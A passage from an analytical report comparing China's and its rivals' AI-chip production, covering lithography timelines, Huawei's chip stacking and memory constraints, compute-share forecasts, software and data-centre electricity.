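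The plan is to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the present rate of five a year with ASML's 130. Twenty machines as good as ASML's would still matter to SMIC. A machine that exposes 140 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time makes about 70,000 exposures a month. If each 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, one machine can support about 1,750 wafers a month and 20 machines about 35,000, close to the monthly capacity Goldman expects SMIC to add each year.

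Aishengna's machines still trail ASML's in performance and build quality, and chipmakers could need many months to qualify them for production, according to a report on Slashdot, a technology news site. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back output. China can still import an older ASML model that can make 7-nanometre chips, although a bill before the US Congress would end those sales. From 2021 to 2024, China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds. That is about 45 a year, more than twice as many as Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

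A month before the July news, the AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion machines would not be in large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres until the mid-2030s. The news does not contradict that forecast, because the first Chinese machines are still in validation at 28 nanometres, though ChinaTechNews treats it as an embarrassment for the project.

The news suggests a slightly earlier date. The AI Futures Project based its forecast on matching Chinese machines to old ASML models and assuming that China would take as long as ASML did to advance from there. It expected a Chinese equivalent of ASML's 2009 immersion machine in 2027. ASML took six more years to produce a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC began commercial production at that node three years later. If Aishengna's machines match the 2009 model, China is a year ahead of the forecast, and the same method gives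 a 7-nanometre machine in 2032 and commercial production in 2035, instead of 2033 and 2036.

UBS is more optimistic and expects China to start mass-producing immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. Both forecasts could be right, because China could build many machines for 28-nanometre chips several years before it has one that works well at 7 nanometres.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers working under false names built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). It fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not made a working chip.

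The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to the Reuters account on the industry site SemiWiki. Precision optics are among the hardest parts to replicate. ASML gets its EUV mirrors from a subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss, and the subsidiary has no other customers. A machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

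In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype of another essential part, the light source. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that the product will be ready for the market in three to five years. But the prototype's output is only 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's first machines for volume production had about 250 watts, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long with the prototype.

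The South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho thinks China may be publicising such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are futile. He says a South Korean firm could make a similar claim about its own light source, but that the claim would have little significance for commercial production (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

### From prototype to volume production

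Forecasts of Chinese EUV seem to conflict partly because they refer to different stages of development, which can be far apart, as they were for ASML. The AI Futures Project criticises a question on the prediction site Metaculus for asking when China will have a "fully functional" machine, since a single prototype might qualify many years before factories could use the technology.

| Stage | ASML and its customers | China |
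|---|---|---|
| First demonstration machine | 2006 | 2025 |
| First working chip | 2008 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) |
| First machine for volume production | 2017 | after 2030 (Epoch AI) or after 2036 (UBS) |
| Commercial production of 5-nanometre chips | 2020 | 2037 to 2044 (AI Futures Project) |

The working chip of 2008 was a test chip by AMD and IBM that used EUV to print only one layer. ASML and its customers needed another 12 years to reach commercial production at 5 nanometres, though Samsung and TSMC had used EUV for some 7-nanometre chips a year earlier. Most of that time went into making the machines powerful and reliable enough to process thousands of wafers at a useful yield.

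If the Chinese project makes its first chip between 2028 and 2030 and then progresses at ASML's pace, commercial production would begin between 2040 and 2042. At twice ASML's pace, it would begin between 2034 and 2036. The official goal for 2028 is therefore compatible with forecasts of commercial production in the late 2030s.

China could well be faster than ASML because it knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon to fuel its light source before it settled on droplets of tin, and China can start with tin. It can also hire ASML's former engineers, take apart the DUV machines it owns and steal designs. A state fund of about $48 billion explicitly targets lithography. AI systems can also help by writing the machines' software and replacing some experiments with simulations. The AI Futures Project considers AI's help a large source of uncertainty, since ASML had nothing comparable in the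 2010s.

But ASML also had help that China lacks. Its main suppliers were world leaders before they began work on EUV. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company, and TSMC's engineers worked closely with ASML's to get the machines ready for production. SMIC has less experience, and its low yields leave fewer good wafers for testing new machines.

A delay in any one component can also hold up the whole machine. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market even for the photoresists that DUV machines use, and have barely started on those for EUV. Money alone may not solve such problems. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese state funding often leads to duplicated work and ties up resources in projects that are not technically viable.

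Commercial EUV production in China before 2030 is therefore very unlikely. The mid-2030s are possible if the project makes its first chips on time and then moves about twice as fast as ASML did, but the late 2030s are a better central estimate.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted in September 2026 that China would have its own advanced lithography machines by 2030, calling it "just a matter of time" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*). He thinks China's strength in high-volume production will help it close the gap in three to four years, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). His date falls within UBS's range if he means immersion DUV, but it is several years earlier than the other forecasts if he means EUV in volume production. ASML's history suggests that producing in volume is the hardest part.

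Huang also has a commercial interest in the question. He says in Ma (2025), *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, and he has urged Washington to take a more nuanced approach to controls. If China will soon make advanced chips anyway, the controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. His prediction could still be right, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast that includes its reasoning.

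### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei plans to make denser chips without EUV by splitting a processor's circuits between two or more stacked logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across a die, which saves power and time.

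The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps in ordinary memory stacks can provide. Huawei therefore relies on hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on one die directly to those on another. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its memory chips, and China has large packaging companies with decades of experience. But logic is harder to stack than memory, because it runs hotter and tolerates fewer defects.

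Huawei is starting with phone processors. It reports that its first partly folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor and uses 41% less power. Its AI chips will follow in 2030, starting with the Ascend 990. Huawei aims to reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

Huawei's roadmap for phone chips goes from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Two layers at the 2025 density would hold at most 310 million, so Huawei will need a third layer, denser layers or both to reach 400 million.

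Yield is a serious obstacle for large AI chips, because a stack works only if every die in it works. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of two-layer stacks do (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, so about 1% of two-layer stacks made from them do. For Huawei's newer, smaller Ascend dies, about one stack in eight works. These figures exclude failures in the bonding itself.

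Testing the dies first would reduce the waste. If Huawei bonded only working dies of 800 square millimetres, it would get about eight times as many good stacks from the same wafers. But testing is difficult when each layer contains only part of a circuit, and bonding whole wafers together makes it impossible to pick out the good dies. Heat is another problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds.

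LogicFolding also would not relieve a shortage of wafers. A two-layer chip uses twice as much silicon as a flat chip with the same footprint, so SMIC would get no more transistors from each wafer, and bonding failures would leave fewer that work. The technique can make each Ascend chip more powerful, but Huawei would make fewer chips unless SMIC expanded.

Nvidia also plans to stack logic, starting with its Feynman chips in 2028. Epoch AI assumes two layers of a 1.6-nanometre process, which would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend chip. Huawei hopes to reach 400 million in its phone chips in 2031, which would still be below the level assumed for Nvidia in 2028.

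China can still buy most of the machines it needs for stacking. Epoch AI lists the main steps, their suppliers and whether export controls cover them:

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
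| Bonding whole wafers together | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and flaws | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls matter more once Huawei stacks more than two layers, because a middle layer needs vertical connections through its silicon to reach the layers above and below it. Two-layer chips depend mainly on the bonding machines, which China can still import and seems to be buying in large numbers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of machines that bond single dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

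LogicFolding would therefore reduce China's need for EUV but leave it dependent on other foreign tools. All the suppliers in the table are in the allied bloc, whose governments could restrict bonding machines as they have restricted lithography. Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so restrictions are likely to achieve less the longer those governments wait.

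## AI chip output: from logic and memory to total compute

Memory limits China's AI chip output much more than logic does. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Chinese suppliers could provide enough logic dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. This is why Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output starts from the memory supply.

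### From memory wafers to compute

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. A factory stacks them eight or twelve high, and CXMT is only beginning to do this in volume. Epoch AI turns its wafers into compute in five steps, which for 2026 go roughly as follows:

1. **Wafers.** SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so only those started by July count towards 2026. If capacity rises steadily, that makes about 100,000 wafers.
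2. **Yield.** One bad layer can ruin a stack, so if each layer has a 95% chance of success, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, and 54% of twelve-layer stacks.
3. **Huawei's share.** Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. A smaller producer, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Together they give Huawei the memory from about 85,000 wafers.
4. **Chips.** That memory is enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, or fewer than three chips per wafer.
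5. **Compute.** At half the speed of an H100 each, these chips are worth about 120,000 H100e.

In the same model, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM, enough for 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are the model's most important inputs, and CXMT has little track record in HBM to judge them by. Goujon and colleagues call its plans unproven. But forecasts for the company have risen. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its capacity for all kinds of memory to be about 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. In the newer figures, HBM is 20% of CXMT's capacity in 2028, which implies a total of 500,000 wafers a month that year.

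The present memory shortage has raised prices for ordinary DRAM, which has increased CXMT's revenue and will help pay for new factories. The high prices also make HBM less attractive to CXMT, because making it takes wafers away from ordinary DRAM, which the company already makes well.

### Where Huawei's 2026 chips come from

Huawei will make far more than 240,000 chips in 2026 because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI estimates a total of 1.5 million chips, with 880,000 H100e of compute. The last column of the table divides that compute among the chips according to their speed.

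| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Low-power DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei uses the 950PR to work around the HBM shortage. Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the model from memory again for each token. The 950PR has slow memory, so it suits the first stage. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies but two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

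The 910C depends on high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms bought before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues put the total at 13 million stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and will use up the rest in 2026.

The smuggling estimate is much weaker. Epoch AI based it on two distributors of Samsung products that analysts suspect of supplying HBM to China. It treated their unusually high revenue as sales of restricted memory at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this route had already closed by September 2025, though others might exist.

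The total is close to Huawei's own plans, and Epoch AI notes that the *Wall Street Journal* also reported a figure of 1.5 million for 2026. This support is only partly independent, because Epoch AI took its number for the 950PR from a report of what Huawei intended to ship. An earlier plan had a different mix of chips. According to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, more than Epoch AI thinks the remaining memory can support.

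Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and its chips have, on average, between six and seven times the compute of Huawei's. Huawei's total compute output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. More than two fifths of Huawei's compute depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei cannot replace.

### From a memory shortage to weaker chips

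Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even with the high estimate for Huawei and the low estimate for Nvidia, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share doubles from 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. The 4% figure for 2026 is not comparable with that 1% because it includes chips with every kind of memory. If Huawei also kept making 750,000 chips a year with low-power memory and the 950PR's speed, its 2028 share would be about 1.4%.

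The gap in compute equals the gap in usable memory multiplied by the gap in compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI's figures show how much the two factors change:

| Nvidia relative to Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's memory supply grows almost twelvefold from a very small base. Its 240,000 chips in 2026 need 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM, and the model implies roughly 270 million gigabytes in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's supply grows from about 1.7 billion gigabytes to 2.9 billion.

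But Nvidia gets much more compute than Huawei from each additional gigabyte of HBM. Nvidia needs about 70 gigabytes per H100e in 2026 and only about 30 in 2028, while Huawei's requirement rises from about 190 gigabytes to 270. Huawei's chips become faster, but their memory capacity grows more quickly than their speed, so a given amount of HBM supports less compute than before.

Both companies have published roadmaps. Huawei announced its roadmap in September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025). The table gives 4-bit arithmetic speed in petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) and memory bandwidth in terabytes a second. The figures for Rubin Ultra are Epoch AI's estimates.

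| Chip | Expected date | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 4 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | already shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38 | 31 |

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package, which somewhat reduces yield. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages.

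Huawei could make more chips from its HBM by putting less memory beside each logic die. It would then need more logic for every gigabyte, and SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit instead. Extra memory helps Huawei most now, while it has logic dies to spare. By 2028, its weaker chips will account for almost as much of the gap as its smaller memory supply.

Nvidia's 2028 figure is uncertain because the company has not decided how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Early reports said a terabyte, but more recent ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes, because HBM is scarce for Nvidia too. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If the chip had 512 gigabytes and the same speed, Nvidia could make only about half as many chips from the same memory, and Huawei's share would be closer to 2% than 1%. If Rubin Ultra were twice as fast as Rubin, which Epoch AI also considers possible, Huawei's share would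 be lower.

Launch dates strongly affect comparisons between single chips. Nvidia's lead reaches 17.5 times in 2027 because Rubin will be on sale for most of the year before the Ascend 960 arrives. Huawei has already brought one chip forward. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) describes a plan to install the 950DT in Huawei's own data centres in August instead of the fourth quarter. If the Ascend 960 also came out early, at the start of 2027, Nvidia's lead would be about 9 times for most of that year. Huawei's total output would change much less, because the 960 would draw on the same supply of HBM.

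### Memory bandwidth

The H100e leaves out memory speed, which matters most for tasks such as writing long answers for many users. Training usually does more arithmetic per byte of data read, so it depends less on memory speed.

Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that its chips with Chinese HBM will have 1.4% of the total bandwidth of Nvidia's chips in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. In 2026, the two companies will get about the same bandwidth per gigabyte, so almost the whole gap will come from Nvidia having more memory. By 2028, Nvidia will get 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei.

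The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic because memory has improved more slowly than logic across the industry, so being three or four years behind hurts Huawei less. Huawei's lower prices also help. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, then per dollar the two chips offer the same bandwidth, while the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic. China is therefore closer to Nvidia in running AI models than in training them, although 3% is still a very small share.

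By either measure, the ratio gap narrows between 2026 and 2028 if only Chinese HBM counts, but the absolute gap in compute grows from about 23 million H100e to nearly 100 million. The time lag is more than four years. McGuire reports that Nvidia's chief executive said production in 2025, at 4 to 5 million chips, was double that of 2024. If most of the 2024 chips were about as fast as an H100, Nvidia made around 2 million H100e in 2024, twice what Huawei would make in 2028.

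### What if China had much more memory?

Epoch AI tests its result with an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers supply. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

Even 11 million H100e may be too high, because the calculation leaves out the supply of logic dies. That output would take roughly 11 million chips as fast as the Ascend 960, but the most optimistic estimate by Goujon and colleagues for 2027 is enough logic dies for a little over 6 million Ascends. Smuggling memory on a smaller scale could still make a real difference to Huawei. An extra 27 million gigabytes, a tenth of Huawei's projected supply from China in 2028, would add about 100,000 H100e.

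A second scenario extends to 2030. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could reasonably have ten times as much HBM capacity by then as at the end of 2026. In its optimistic case, it assumes that all Chinese producers together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That is an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

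Most of this growth comes from assuming that China will have more than five times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's Ascend 980 will do three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as a 144-gigabyte 950DT. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, so Epoch AI extrapolates the trend of speed doubling with each generation and guesses the amount of memory. If arithmetic per gigabyte did not improve, the same wafers would give Huawei only 4 to 6 million H100e.

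The scenario would also require a lot of logic. Huawei would have to make 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each eight times as fast as a 950. That would take about 50,000 to 70,000 logic wafers a month, assuming that the extra speed came only from more silicon and SMIC's 20% gain in density, that each wafer had room for 140 dies, and that half of them worked. Morgan Stanley expects China to have about 50,000 wafers a month for all its AI chips in 2030. Even with abundant memory, Huawei would be short of logic unless better designs got more performance out of each die.

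Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 would equal 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Nvidia will almost certainly make more in 2030 than in 2028. If its output grew by half each year, it would reach about 225 million H100e, and Huawei's output would be 5% to 8% of that. Huawei would still be making less than Nvidia did in 2026. But a rise from 1% to even 5% of Nvidia's output in two years would be fast, and by then China would be substantially narrowing the gap in relative terms.

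### How the other forecasts compare

Other forecasters give very different numbers of chips, mostly because they count different things.

| Forecast | Year | Ascend chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 1.5 million | just under 4% |
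| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Goujon and colleagues, logic dies only | 2027 | 1.2 million to over 6 million | – |

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 chips that year to below 300,000 in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign memory. Epoch AI expects output to nearly double. Both rely on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT, and they nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Their forecasts differ mainly because of Huawei's 950PR. Patel and colleagues mentioned low-power memory as an alternative to HBM but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR to use low-power memory for the stage of inference where bandwidth matters least.

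McGuire assumes chip numbers rather than deriving them from memory or wafers. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia's output grows from 4.5 million to just over 10 million. Huawei's total compute falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though its chip count grows faster, because Nvidia's chips improve quickly and the Ascend 950 is, by its specifications, slightly slower than the 910C it replaces.

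People often quote these percentages without the words "high case", which makes them look like central estimates. McGuire's median case has half as many Ascend chips. The high case for 2027 looks very high given the memory it would require. Even at 96 gigabytes each, its 4 million chips would need 384 million gigabytes, about 40% more than Epoch AI's model implies Chinese producers will supply to Huawei in 2028. Huawei could make that many chips only with large amounts of low-power or foreign memory.

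McGuire also writes that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This holds if the increase is measured from 2025, but not from his 2027 forecast, since a hundred times 2% is twice Nvidia's output. A hundred times the 2025 figure of 800,000 chips is 80 million. Since 4 million chips would give Huawei 2% of Nvidia's output, 80 million would give it about 40%.

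At the low end of the range given by Goujon and colleagues, AI chips receive a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity and yields are very poor. At the high end, they receive half of that capacity, and half of the dies work. The analysts add that a lack of HBM will limit the number of finished chips. If Huawei finished 6 million Ascend 950s despite this shortage, they would amount to about 3 million H100e, or 13% of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

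They also note that Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The two numbers are similar, but one Blackwell does several times as much arithmetic as an Ascend. The Nvidia figure may count each of a Blackwell's two dies separately, as Nvidia has done in naming its systems. That would explain why Epoch AI and McGuire both use a lower figure, 4.5 million, for 2025.

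### Morgan Stanley's 76% and 86%

In a report of 11 March 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that China would make 76% of its own AI chips by 2030 (GMT8 Press, *Morgan Stanley*; Index.vn, *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*; report title and date from valley.town, *260311 MS*). In its next report, on 26 April, the bank raised its forecast to 86% (Chan, Yu and colleagues, *China's AI Accelerators*).

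For those two reports, 76% is a better figure than 86% because it matches the dollar amounts. Chan and colleagues expect Chinese companies to sell $51 billion of AI chips in 2030, or 76% of a $67 billion market. Coverage of the March forecast gives the same two amounts. The 86% could be a misprint that the analysts repeated, or a revision that they did not carry through to the sales figures.

The bank has since revised its forecast again, to self-sufficiency of about 70% in a $91 billion market, according to 杨 in *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？*. That implies Chinese sales of about $64 billion, a quarter more than before. The self-sufficiency figure fell even though the bank raised its forecast for Chinese production, because it raised its estimate of demand even more.

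Chan and colleagues calculate demand from spending by cloud companies, telecom operators and government bodies, which they expect to total $130 billion in 2030. Servers account for 90% of that spending, AI servers for 85% of the server budget, and AI chips for 80% of the value of an AI server. That implies about $80 billion of AI chips, and the difference from $67 billion presumably reflects Chinese companies' spending on data centres abroad.

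On the supply side, the analysts expect the wafers available for AI chips to increase from 8,000 a month in 2025 to 50,000 in 2030, and the yield to rise from 20% to 50%. The number of working dies would then grow almost 16-fold. The assumptions listed for this forecast don't include memory, though the analysts mention China's dependence on Korean HBM. If HBM remains the limit, fewer of those dies will become chips.

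The price of an Ascend 950PR allows a rough check of the forecast. Chan and colleagues put it at about $8,600, so $51 billion would buy around 6 million chips. At 128 gigabytes each, they would need about 760 million gigabytes of memory, nearly three times what Epoch AI's model implies for Huawei's supply of Chinese-made HBM in 2028. China could plausibly have that much by 2030, so the forecast is compatible with the growth in its memory production. It is also compatible with a very large allied lead, since 6 million chips of that speed would equal only 3 million H100e, although chips in 2030 should be faster and more expensive.

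A comparison by value leads to the same conclusion. 杨 writes that the later report forecasts a world market for AI semiconductors of about $753 billion in 2030. Chinese sales of $64 billion would be 8.5% of that, if both figures cover the same products.

### Companies outside the comparison

Epoch AI and McGuire compare only Huawei and Nvidia, which leaves out important companies on both sides. Cambricon is the best known of the omitted Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* quotes analysts who expect Cambricon and Huawei to gain most from the shift away from Nvidia and AMD. On the allied side, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's.

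McGuire estimates the compute of two other chip designers, Cambricon and Google. If Cambricon made 300,000 of its best chips, they would have 12% as much compute as Huawei's in his high case for 2025. Google's chips for the same year would have 34% as much as Nvidia's. Including both companies would lower China's share from 5% to about 4.2%. Including AMD and Amazon would lower it further, while including the other Chinese designers would raise it.

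The HBM shares in Epoch AI's model also suggest that comparing only Huawei and Nvidia makes China look somewhat stronger than it is. Based on those shares, the gap between China and the allied democracies is about one and a half times the gap between the two companies in both 2026 and 2028.

The estimate excludes Chinese-designed chips that depend on foreign suppliers. Chan and colleagues report that TSMC makes chips for Iluvatar, a Shanghai company, within the limits of the export rules. MetaX, another Shanghai designer, uses memory from suppliers including Samsung for its newest chip. Such chips may count as domestic supply in a self-sufficiency ratio, but China could lose them if the rules became stricter.

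### Software and very large clusters

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could run if it never had to wait for data. In practice, chips often wait, and software largely determines how long. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis found one Nvidia system produced almost five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another. Peak speed can therefore be a poor guide to how chips compare in use.

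Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. If all of Huawei's chips fell short of their rated speeds by the same proportion, the total compute of its 2026 output would be just under 3% of Nvidia's instead of just under 4%.

The shortfall may shrink. Chinese developers have good reason to fix CANN's weaknesses because they have few other chips to choose from, and Huawei has opened much of the code to them. The Ascend 950 also supports a style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make existing software easier to adapt. TrendForce reports that DeepSeek's V4 model already runs on the Ascend 950, which is progress in inference. But DeepSeek's earlier failure with Huawei's chips was in training, which is harder to spread across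 thousands of processors.

Better software can help Huawei only to a limited extent. Huawei's customers currently get less out of each unit of peak speed than Nvidia's customers do. Even if they got twice as much as Nvidia's customers, Huawei compute equal to 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 would be worth only 2% of Nvidia's.

Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area.

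The systems differ in how well distant chips can communicate. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei's SuperPoD cannot do this across its thousands of chips. It has 8 groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data passing between groups shares links that may be congested. The design works best when the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips. It suits models made up of many small "experts", because each chip can hold a few of them and the messages between chips are short. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well a full SuperPoD performs.

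Connecting chips also doesn't increase their number. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, including those with smuggled memory, would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. In McGuire's high case, Huawei could build about 600 by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 of its smaller racks. A few SuperPoDs could be enough for a Chinese developer to train a large model, but their chips would be unavailable for serving the country's users.

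## Electricity for data centres

Electricity is China's strongest AI input. China adds power plants quickly, and many of its coal plants run less than half the time, while the United States and Europe struggle to connect new data centres to their grids. But China's advantage is reduced because its chips need more electricity for the same work, and it has far too few of them to use its spare power.

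### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and usable power

A gigawatt (GW) measures how much power a plant can produce, or a data centre can draw, at one moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the energy delivered over a period. A 1 GW plant running without a break for a year delivers 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

Few data centres run at full power all year. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, estimate each site's yearly consumption roughly as follows:

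energy = 8,760 hours × power × share of the plan that gets built × share of the site in use × load factor × overhead

The load factor is the average power draw as a share of the maximum. The overhead accounts for cooling and other equipment, and applies only where the power figure is for the computers alone. Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres in the United States to have 35.3 GW of capacity in 2030 and to use 177 TWh that year. At full power all year, they would use about 309 TWh.

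A country can have plenty of generating capacity and energy and still lack power where and when a data centre needs it. Chinese grid operators left 4.1% of wind power and 3.2% of solar power unused in 2024, and more than 5% of each in 2025, according to the energy association AEA, partly because of grid bottlenecks. The International Energy Agency does not expect electricity demand in the European Union to return to its 2021 level before 2028. Europe's power stations have therefore met higher demand than today's, but a new data centre may still wait years for a grid connection.

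The difference is especially large in the United Kingdom. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that the 140 data centres proposed there could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand. Xie and colleagues expect British AI data centres to reach only 1.4 GW by 2030. The two figures cover different sets of sites, but proposals are a poor guide to how much capacity will be running.

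### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The 2030 total would be about 3% of the world's electricity, or a constant load of 108 GW. The agency expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under present and planned policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

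The country figures in the table come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025). They are still usable because the agency's newer central forecast is close to the old one. The last column converts the extra energy into a constant load.

| Growth in data centres' electricity use, 2024–2030 | TWh a year | Constant load |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 240 | 27 GW |
| China | 175 | 20 GW |
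| Europe | 45 | 5 GW |
| Japan | 15 | 2 GW |

The United States, Europe and Japan together would add 300 TWh, 1.7 times as much as China. South Korea is already a substantial user. Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres used 57.2 TWh worldwide in 2024, including 45.5 TWh in the United States, China and South Korea, although the United States alone accounted for 38 TWh.

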